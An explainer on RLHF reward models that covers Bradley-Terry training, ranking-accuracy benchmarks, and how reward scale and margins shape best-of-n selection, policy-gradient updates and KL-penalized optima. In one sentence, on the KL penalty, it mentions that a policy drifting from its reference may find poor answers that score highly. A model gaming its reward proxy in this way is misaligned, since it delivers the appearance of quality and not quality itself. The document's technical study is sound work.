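# Why reward scale and margin matter beyond a reward model's ranking accuracy

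## How reward models are trained, tested and used

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, that estimates how good the answer is. Developers use rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training for language models that can already predict text and follow instructions. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. They want to raise the ground-truth reward, which is the actual quality of the answers, but nobody can compute it directly, so they use the reward model's score as a proxy.

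Researchers mostly judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, roughly how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. Suppose one reward model scores answers A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them as 0, 0.01 and 2. Both models rank the answers in the same order, so their ranking accuracy is the same, even though the second model gives A and B almost the same score.

*RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards from comparisons, argues that the finished language model depends on which of the two reward models supplied the rewards. Its derivation starts from the policy update, leaves out the safeguards that practical algorithms add, and concludes that reward differences must be proportional to the real differences in quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises the doubt that, if people only observe which of two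 answers someone preferred, there may be no true number for the reward differences to be proportional to.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. A labeler, either a person or another language model, sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. That answer is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Some labelers also grade how strongly they prefer the chosen answer, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the most common practice is to discard that grade and keep only which answer was preferred.

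To build the scorer, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to one observed choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that every item has a positive strength $p$ and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, gives

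$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the reward gap, also called the margin, so adding the same constant to both rewards does not change it. With a gap of 0, either answer is equally likely to be preferred. The higher-scoring answer is preferred 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 88% of the time with a gap of 2.

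Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The size of the gap therefore already matters in training, even though the labels record only which answer was preferred. If the labeler preferred B to A, both models in the example rank the pair correctly, but their losses differ. The first model has a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.31. The second has a gap of 0.01 and a loss of 0.69, almost the same as that of a model that scores both answers equally.

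### From scores to a new policy

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's answers, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over the current policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for quality, and a policy that moves far enough from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ may find poor answers that score highly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight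 of the divergence relative to the reward, so multiplying every reward by ten without changing $\beta$ cuts the penalty's relative weight to a tenth. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common in training on reasoning problems, where many developers turn them off entirely.

A language model can write far too many different answers for anyone to compute the expected reward exactly. Policy gradient methods estimate the direction of improvement from samples instead. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the optimizer changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

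$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes this answer more likely. The factor $A$ is the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus a baseline, ideally the average reward of the policy's answers to that prompt. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Subtracting a baseline that is the same for every answer to the prompt makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing the expected update.

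Suppose the policy currently writes A, B and C with equal probability and there is no KL penalty. The average reward is then 1 under the first reward model and 0.67 under the second.

| Answer | First model: reward | First model: advantage | Second model: reward | Second model: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.66 |
| C | 2 | +1 | 2 | +1.33 |

Under the first model, the update doesn't push B up or down. Under the second, it pushes B down almost exactly as hard as A. Both updates push C in the same direction, but with different strength.

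Three algorithms recur in the research on this subject, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the baseline, and stops pushing on a sampled answer once its probability has moved a set distance in the intended direction.
- REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one.
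- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and typically keeps PPO's limit on the update.

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Given A, B and C, the system would return C with either reward model in the example.

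### How benchmarks measure ranking accuracy

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. Each item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer, which the reward model scores separately. Accuracy is the percentage of items where the chosen answer gets the higher score, so guessing yields 50%.

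Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the general definition. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of answers, the accuracy of a reward model $r$ with respect to the ground-truth reward $r_G$ is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r)=\Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

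The sign is 1, 0 or −1, so if two answers are truly equally good, the reward model is right only when it gives them exactly equal scores. Accuracy on a set of prompts is the average over the set.

Newer tests often use more than two answers. In most of RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, each prompt comes with one correct answer $y^+$ and three incorrect ones, and the reward model succeeds only if

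$$r(x,y^+) > \max\big\{r(x,y^-_1),\,r(x,y^-_2),\,r(x,y^-_3)\big\}.$$

The order of the three incorrect answers does not affect the score. Random guessing now scores 25%, which leaves more room between a good reward model and chance. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic ("Focus"), and questions with several right answers ("Ties"). Only the Ties score takes the gaps between rewards into account.

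Accuracy is appealing partly because it needs little data. People only have to say which answer is better, not by how much. Accuracy can also be used to compare reward models that score on different scales. Lambert and colleagues found that the magnitude and distribution of scores on their benchmark varied between reward models, and that few models' scores were centered on zero. A gap of 1 might be large for one model and trivial for another, so a measure such as average squared error would partly reflect an arbitrary choice of units. Lambert and colleagues left open which distribution of rewards is best for reinforcement learning.

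*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* questions whether a true numerical reward exists, so it measures a reward model's error through pairwise win rates, which stay the same when the reward scale changes. This argument for ignoring scale is strongest when each pair has a single label. If a hundred people judge the same pair, a split of 73 to 27 differs from a split of 50 to 50, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the two splits into reward gaps of about 1 and 0. The gaps can therefore have an empirical meaning, provided that people's disagreements follow that model.

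### On-policy and off-policy accuracy

Accuracy, as defined above, depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the pairs come. On-policy accuracy uses pairs of answers from the policy being trained, while off-policy accuracy uses answers from other sources. Public benchmarks are off-policy for almost all their users. The answers in RewardBench 2, for example, come from 20 different models and from human writers. One of the easier parts of the original RewardBench pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Two answers from one policy to the same prompt will usually be closer in quality and therefore harder to rank.

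Razin and colleagues point out that during training the reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, so a benchmark score can mislead when the benchmark's prompts or answers differ from those. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also stresses testing on prompts close to those used in training. Even an on-policy measurement goes out of date, because the policy changes with every update and begins to write answers that were rare when it was measured. For best-of-n, the policy stays fixed, but the relevant prompts are those users send after deployment.

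### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Applying any strictly increasing function to a reward model's scores does not change its accuracy, even if the function differs from prompt to prompt. Such a function can change several distinct properties that discussions of reward "size" often confuse with one another.

The simplest property of a set of reward scores is its zero point. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 have the same gaps as 0, 1 and 2. The next simplest is the reward scale, which is the unit of measurement. Scores of 0, 10 and 20 have gaps ten times as large as 0, 1 and 2, in the same proportions.

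The two reward models from the beginning of the section differ in the relative size of the gaps between their scores. In the first, the step from B to C is as large as the step from A to B. In the second, it is 199 times as large, so no change of zero point or unit can turn one set of scores into the other. The proportionality that *RRC* requires concerns only the relative size of the gaps, since it leaves the unit and zero point free.

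The spread of rewards over the answers a policy is likely to write depends on both the policy and the reward model. Researchers measure it by the reward variance, the variance of the rewards over the policy's answers to one prompt. If A, B and C are equally likely, the variance is 0.67 for the first model and 0.88 for the second. If the policy writes C only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the first model has the higher variance, at 0.27 compared with 0.04.

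Calibration is how closely the probabilities implied by the rewards match the frequencies observed in people's choices. For more than two answers, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) uses the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry in which the probability that an answer is ranked first is its $e^r$ divided by the sum of $e^r$ over all the answers. By this formula, C has a 67% chance of being the favorite among the three under the first reward model and a 79% chance under the second. Calibration also depends on the scale of the rewards: doubling all of the first model's scores leaves every ranking unchanged but raises the implied chance that people prefer B to A from 73% to 88%, and at most one of those figures can match how often people choose B.

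## What preference training fixes and leaves open about reward size

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the gaps between rewards, so preference training can constrain a reward model's scale but not its zero point. If many people judge each pair, their rate of disagreement determines the scale. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, in which case the scale depends largely on how long the developer trains the network and with what settings.

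### The zero point is arbitrary for every prompt

The training loss depends only on the gaps between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone to the reward of every answer to $x$ leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a cooking question 0, 1 and 2, and three answers to a programming question 100, 101 and 102. Subtracting 100 from the programming scores would not change the loss, so a programming answer that scores 100 is not necessarily better than a cooking answer that scores 2.

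The offset does no harm in best-of-n sampling, which compares answers to the same prompt, or in policy gradient training with a baseline for each prompt, where subtracting the prompt's average reward also removes the offset. It matters when a developer pools answers to many prompts and, for example, keeps the highest-scoring 30% as training data.

Other kinds of data would determine the offsets. If people compared answers to different prompts $x$ and $x'$, the reward gap would contain $c(x)-c(x')$, so a wrong difference in offsets would raise the loss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) found no inherent advantage in limiting comparisons to answers that share a prompt, although most datasets do so. Absolute ratings with a squared-error loss would also work, because the loss grows when all of a prompt's rewards are too high or too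 low.

In an ordinary reward model, the offsets are arbitrary, but similar prompts tend to get similar offsets because the same weights score every prompt. Regularization, meaning any extra term or setting that discourages extreme weights or outputs, can also link the offsets of different prompts. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for images and text, tested a penalty on the squared sum of the chosen and rejected rewards, which is smallest when the two rewards lie symmetrically around zero. Such a penalty sets the same zero point for a prompt with two excellent answers as for one with two terrible answers. The paper's default training recipe omits this penalty.

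Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how comparable scores are across prompts. They applied six public reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, to HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4. Keeping the 30% of answers with the highest raw scores gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. Selecting by the adjusted scores lowered the average rating for all six models, and by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three trained on pairs. The prompt-level offsets evidently contained real information about which prompts had better answers, even though removing them would not have changed the Bradley-Terry loss.

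That information is an unreliable by-product. On HelpSteer2, a successor dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores but almost none of the variance in human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also fine-tuned a small language model on HelpSteer ratings, once with a loss that included each prompt's average rating and once with a loss that, like Bradley-Terry, ignored it. The second version ranked slightly more pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (76.1%, against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower.

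### Disagreement between labelers sets the scale

Suppose a share $p$ of labelers prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $d$ be the reward gap between them. The average loss over the labels, and its derivative, are

$$\ell(d)=-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d),\qquad \ell'(d)=\sigma(d)-p.$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(d)=p$, which means

$$d=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Share preferring $y_1$ | Best-fitting gap |
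|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| 90% | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| 99% | ln 99 ≈ 4.60 |
| 100% | infinite |

Changing the scale now raises the loss. For a pair with 75% agreement, the average loss is 0.56 at the best gap, 0.65 if the gap doubles, and 0.59 if it halves.

The labelers' inconsistency determines the unit of reward. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each labeler perceives an answer's quality with some error, and that the difference between the errors on two answers follows the standard logistic distribution. If people judged more consistently, the same difference in quality would produce a larger reward gap. The ratios between gaps also depend on the logistic assumption. The gap for 99% agreement is 4.2 times the gap for 75% agreement under Bradley-Terry, but 3.4 times under the older Thurstone model, which assumes normally distributed errors.

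Even a perfectly estimated reward gap measures how much people agree on which answer is better, which can differ from how much the difference matters. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly everyone may prefer the correctly spelled answer, and the gap will be large even though the difference is trivial.

Gaps also have to add up, because each answer has only one score. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the gap between A and C must be 2 ln 3, which implies that 90% prefer A to C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, states that, in general, exact Bradley-Terry rewards exist if and only if the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, and that the rewards are then unique up to an additive constant. If only 75% of people prefer A to C in the example above, no set of rewards fits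 all three pairs. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best fit predicts 68% for A over B and for B over C, and 82% for A over C, instead of the observed 75% for each.

### Which comparisons pin down the gaps

Statisticians developed the theory of the Bradley-Terry model for a fixed set of competitors who meet many times. The matches form a graph in which each competitor is a point and a line joins any two who have met. If the graph falls into separate parts, adding a constant to every score in one part doesn't change the probability of any observed result, so the graph must be connected for all the gaps between scores to have definite values. For the best-fitting gaps to be finite, each group must also have at least one win over the other, however the competitors are split into two groups. If one group won every match between them, raising all its scores would always improve the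 fit.

Leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes easily meet these conditions. Sun and colleagues cite one with 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. Estimating $N$ scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, but reward model training data typically has only $N/2$ for $N$ answers. Nearly every answer is unique and appears in only one pair, so the graph consists of isolated pairs with one result each.

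A single labeled pair shows only which answer should score higher. Anything more must come from similarities between answers. A label on one pair also affects the scores of other answers that the network represents similarly, so two nearly identical pairs with opposite labels act like one pair that received both labels. Sun and colleagues prove that a network can learn the true preference probabilities this way as the data grow, provided that the true reward varies smoothly enough with the representation and that training comes close to the best possible fit. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) states that without explicit information about preference strength, RLHF must learn it entirely by generalizing between comparisons. A network flexible enough to fit every label separately loses the benefit of the opposing labels.

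### Gaps keep growing when the network can fit every label

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. With 1,000 labels, the fitted gap between the first two answers stays near its true value of 1. In the single comparison with the third answer, the labeler has a 73% chance of choosing the first, and the best fit then puts the first answer infinitely far above the third. There is a 27% chance that the labeler chooses the third answer, which the best fit then puts infinitely far above the first.

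Suppose each pair in a dataset has one label and the network ranks all the training pairs correctly. Multiplying every reward by a number greater than 1 then enlarges every gap and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite scale minimizes the loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for reward models that learn from graded labels such as "slightly better". These models also learn thresholds that divide reward gaps into grades. Once every training gap falls in the right grade, multiplying the rewards and thresholds by the same factor greater than 1 lowers the loss.

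Ranking errors on the training pairs keep the best scale finite, because the loss on a misranked pair grows roughly in proportion to its gap. If all gaps have the same absolute size and the network ranks 90% of the training pairs correctly, the formula for labelers applies with $p=0.9$, and the best gap is 2.20. At 99%, it is 4.60. The scale can therefore rise simply because the network has memorized more labels.

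The growth is slow because the training signal fades. For one pair with gap $d$, the derivative of the loss $-\log\sigma(d)$ is $\sigma(d)-1$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

The weight $1-\sigma(d)$ is one minus the probability that the reward model gives to the observed choice.

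| Gap | Predicted probability of the observed choice | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

The weight never reaches zero. If each update raises the gap by an amount proportional to the weight, a large gap grows like the logarithm of the number of updates, so each further unit of gap takes about 2.7 times as many updates as the one before. Raising the learning rate tenfold adds about 2.3 to the gap, the same as making ten times as many updates.

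Some pairs also gain ground faster than others for reasons unrelated to people's preferences. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of an update depends on the distance between the network's representations of the two answers as well as on the weight. In the final linear layer, an update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the gap by

$$\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert^2,$$

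where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected answers. At equal gaps, a pair twice as far apart gains four times as much.

To check the effect, Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal reward gaps and found that pairs with more distant representations still produced larger gradients within each group. The reasoning pairs in RewardBench, where a single mistake may separate a correct solution from a wrong one, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. Dividing each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average, improved results on that category by over 5%. After ordinary training, a large reward gap may therefore mean only that two answers have very different representations.

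### What sets the scale in practice

When the loss has no finite minimum, the developer's choices, such as when to end training, determine where the growth stops. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Earlier researchers had noticed that the loss on held-out pairs can rise after the first pass, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the extreme reward gaps that the model learns for rarely compared answers. If the model misranks a held-out pair, widening the gap raises the loss even though accuracy stays the same.

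Label smoothing limits the reward gap directly. It replaces the target probability of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$, so the best gap becomes $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 4.60 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 2.94 for $\varepsilon=0.05$. The developer's choice of $\varepsilon$ then limits the gap, as labelers' disagreement otherwise would. Zhu and colleagues instead propose updating the labels during training, using the model's own predictions to replace hard labels with probabilities. In their analysis, this method learns the true probabilities for pairs with enough labels and largely ignores the rest.

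Weight decay shrinks the network's weights slightly at every update, and the reward gap stops growing when this shrinkage balances the fading gradient from the preference loss. For a single pair whose gap $d$ is one weight $w$ times a representation difference of 1, with a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$, the two balance when $\lambda d=1-\sigma(d)$. The gap is then 1.6 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 3.4 for $\lambda=0.01$.

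Weight decay on the final layer alone may not be enough, because rewards can also grow through the representation vectors that the layer multiplies. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) identify excessive spread in the lengths of these vectors as the main reason Bradley-Terry reward models generalize poorly to unseen inputs. They add a penalty that keeps the sum of the rewards in each training batch near zero, which restrains extreme rewards.

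Afsharrad and colleagues tracked rewards while training a Llama model on graded human preferences. Without regularization, the rewards of chosen answers kept rising and those of rejected answers kept falling, on both training and held-out data. With a penalty on the size of the learned thresholds, held-out rewards settled at around 0 to 2 for chosen answers and −1 to −2 for rejected ones. Plain Bradley-Terry training has no learned thresholds, so these figures do not apply to it directly, but its loss allows the same growth.

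The same researchers also trained a plain Bradley-Terry model, which misranked 433 pairs in RewardBench by an average of 3.8 and by as much as 20. A gap of 20 implies that only about two people in a billion would prefer the lower-scoring answer. Their graded model misranked 282 pairs by an average of 0.5, which they interpret as lower confidence in its mistakes. The drop in the number of errors is informative, but their smaller average size is hard to interpret because the two models may not share a scale. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would also reduce its average to 0.5 without correcting any errors. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried weight decay and saw no improvement, but they selected their models by ranking accuracy, which does not change when rewards are rescaled.

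Developers can reset the scale after training by dividing all rewards by a constant, which is called temperature correction when the aim is to match observed preferences. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports rescaling one model's rewards to between −4 and 4 because the raw scores varied widely. Without such an adjustment, just training the reward model longer on the same comparisons can weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

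## Which methods use only the ranking and which use the size of rewards

An arbitrary scale or a distorted gap between rewards may or may not do harm, depending on how a developer uses the rewards. Some methods give the same result as long as the ranking stays the same, while others give a different result whenever a gap changes.

| Use of the rewards | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
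| Best-of-n | Any strictly increasing function, even a different one for each prompt |
| Selecting the top answers from a pool covering many prompts | One strictly increasing function, the same for all prompts |
| Comparing policies by average reward on the same prompts | An offset for each prompt, and one positive multiplier shared by all prompts |
| Finding the best policy under a KL penalty with fixed $\beta$ | An offset for each prompt |

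### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ picks the answer with the largest reward from $n$ samples. Applying a strictly increasing function to the rewards doesn't change which answer that is, so it doesn't matter for best-of-$n$ if long training has inflated the scale.

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n, however large or small the gaps between its rewards. It picks an answer with the highest ground-truth reward from any set of sampled answers, so no other reward model can do better on any set, or on average.

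A formula in Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, makes the role of the ranking explicit. Let $u(x,y)$ be the share of the policy's answers to $x$ that score lower than $y$. If no two answers have the same reward and each single answer has a negligible probability, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

$$\pi_n(y\mid x)=n\,\pi(y\mid x)\,u(x,y)^{\,n-1}.$$

The reward matters only through $u$, the answer's percentile. With $n=4$, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely as before, and the median answer becomes half as likely.

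When the ranking contains errors, differences in the answers' true quality matter even for best-of-n. Two reward models may each misrank one pair in ten, but if one misranks answers of nearly equal quality and the other ranks dangerous answers above safe ones, the second does far more damage. The size of the gaps between a reward model's own scores still doesn't affect which answer best-of-n selects.

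### Average reward

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their ranking. Suppose one policy always writes an answer with a reward of 1, and another writes answers with rewards of 0 and 2.1 equally often. The second policy has the higher average, 1.05. Taking the square root of every reward preserves the ranking of the three answers, but the first policy now has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.72.

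A policy that can write any answer would write the one worth 2.1 every time, with or without the square root. But the square root can change which policy is best when the outcome also depends on chance after the policy has acted. For example, an AI agent might have to choose between a plan that is certainly worth 1 and a plan that will be worth either 0 or 2.1, depending on luck. The agent cannot guarantee the 2.1, and the square root reverses which plan it should choose.

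Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that positive linear transformations of the reward always preserve the best policy in decision problems with many steps and random outcomes. So does "potential-based shaping", which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state $s$ and adds the change in $\Phi$ to the reward for each step. Without further assumptions about the problem, any other change can make the wrong policy look best.

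In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones and $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every answer, the terms that shaping adds sum to $-\Phi(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt. Shaping therefore shifts the total reward of every answer to a given prompt by the same amount.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which kinds of data contain enough information for which uses. Perfectly consistent comparisons between outcomes reveal only their order, which is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. Comparisons between lotteries would reveal more. For example, a choice between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C would show whether the gap in reward from A to B is larger than the gap from B to C. Enough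 such choices would determine the relative size of all the gaps, leaving only the zero point and unit free. This would not require the logistic assumption about labelers' errors, but ordinary preference pairs contain no lotteries.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, even a uniform change of scale alters the best policy. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

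Solving the first equation for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the training objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method directly on this classical result. The method computes $\pi^*$ over a small set of candidate answers and trains the language model to match those probabilities.

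The constant $Z$ cancels when two answers are compared:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

For two answers that start out equally likely, the better one ends up with these probabilities:

| Reward gap | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.99 |

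All these gaps imply the same ranking, but the resulting policies range from almost no change to near certainty. Because rewards appear only in the ratio $r/\beta$, multiplying them all by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. We therefore can't judge the strength of the penalty from $\beta$ without knowing the reward scale. A value of $\beta$ that lets the policy change a lot when the gaps are 5 will allow almost no change when they are 0.05. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, after a transformation that flattens high rewards, reaching the same divergence required smaller KL coefficients.

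Adjusting $\beta$ can correct a wrong reward scale but not wrong relative gaps between rewards. Suppose answers A, B and C have ground-truth rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the starting policy produces each equally often, so its average ground-truth reward is 1. With $\beta=1$, training on a reward model that scores them 0, 0.01 and 2 raises the average to 1.68. The correct gaps, with $\beta$ chosen to give the same KL divergence, raise it to 1.71. The difference is small because the reward model still scores C much higher than A and B. A reward model that scores the answers 0, 1.99 and 2 also ranks them correctly, but with $\beta=1$ it raises the probability of B almost as much as that of C. The average is then 1.41, compared with 1.52 for the correct gaps at the same divergence, so the policy improves by about a fifth less than it could have.

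Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains no separate reward model. It solves the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward and puts $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ in place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. If each pair has one label, the loss keeps falling as the reward gaps grow, and in DPO the gaps grow by changing the policy's own answer probabilities. The policy can therefore drift far from its starting point at any value of $\beta$.

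Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, describe an alternative, identity policy optimization (IPO), which aims to raise the log odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a target of $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ for every labeled pair. With $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, the same shift that a reward gap of 0.5 produces in the table. The target is the same whether the chosen answer is barely better or vastly better, unless labelers sometimes disagree and the opposing labels pull the shift towards zero.

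### How gaps divide the effort among prompts

The formula for $\pi^*$ applies to each prompt separately, and the reward gap between answers determines how far the policy moves on that prompt. Suppose two prompts each have two answers that are equally likely under the starting policy, with a reward gap of 0.1 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.11 on the first prompt and 0.65 on the second. Multiplying the first prompt's rewards by five would make the two divergences equal without affecting accuracy.

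In a real network, the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, so an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others. For example, a shift towards longer answers might raise the average reward by 1 on one prompt and lower it by 0.2 on three others. The average over all four prompts then rises by 0.1, so training favors the shift. If the rewards are rescaled separately for each prompt so that every change has size 1, the same shift lowers the average by 0.5 and training opposes it, even though the ranking of answers to each prompt is unchanged. So the multiplier in the table at the start of the section has to be the same for all prompts. GRPO breaks this condition by design because it divides by each group's standard deviation.

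It is better to keep the original reward gaps if they reflect how much the choice of answer matters on each prompt. But if the first prompt has a large gap only because its two answers have very different internal representations, the rescaled rewards may give the better policy. Ranking accuracy cannot be used to determine which case applies.

### The argument that order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. They compare it to neural classifiers, which developers routinely use despite their overconfident probabilities because what matters is how often the top choice is right. Similarly, if the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one, the preference probabilities it implies may be wrong, but optimizing either reward leads to the same answers.

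They say the ranking alone is enough for sampling-based optimization, which includes best-of-n, and for contextual bandits, where a learner sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward. RLHF fits the second description, with the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as the action, so the argument appears to cover it.

If only order matters, developers can drop the Bradley-Terry loss, train an ordinary classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, looking at one answer at a time, and use its raw output as the reward. Sun and colleagues tested this in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, using best-of-n selection, in which each reward model picked the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley-Terry models, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The researchers chose best-of-n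 partly because running PPO for every configuration would have required too much computation. Their experiments therefore support the argument for best-of-n, which provably uses only the ranking, but don't test it for reinforcement learning.

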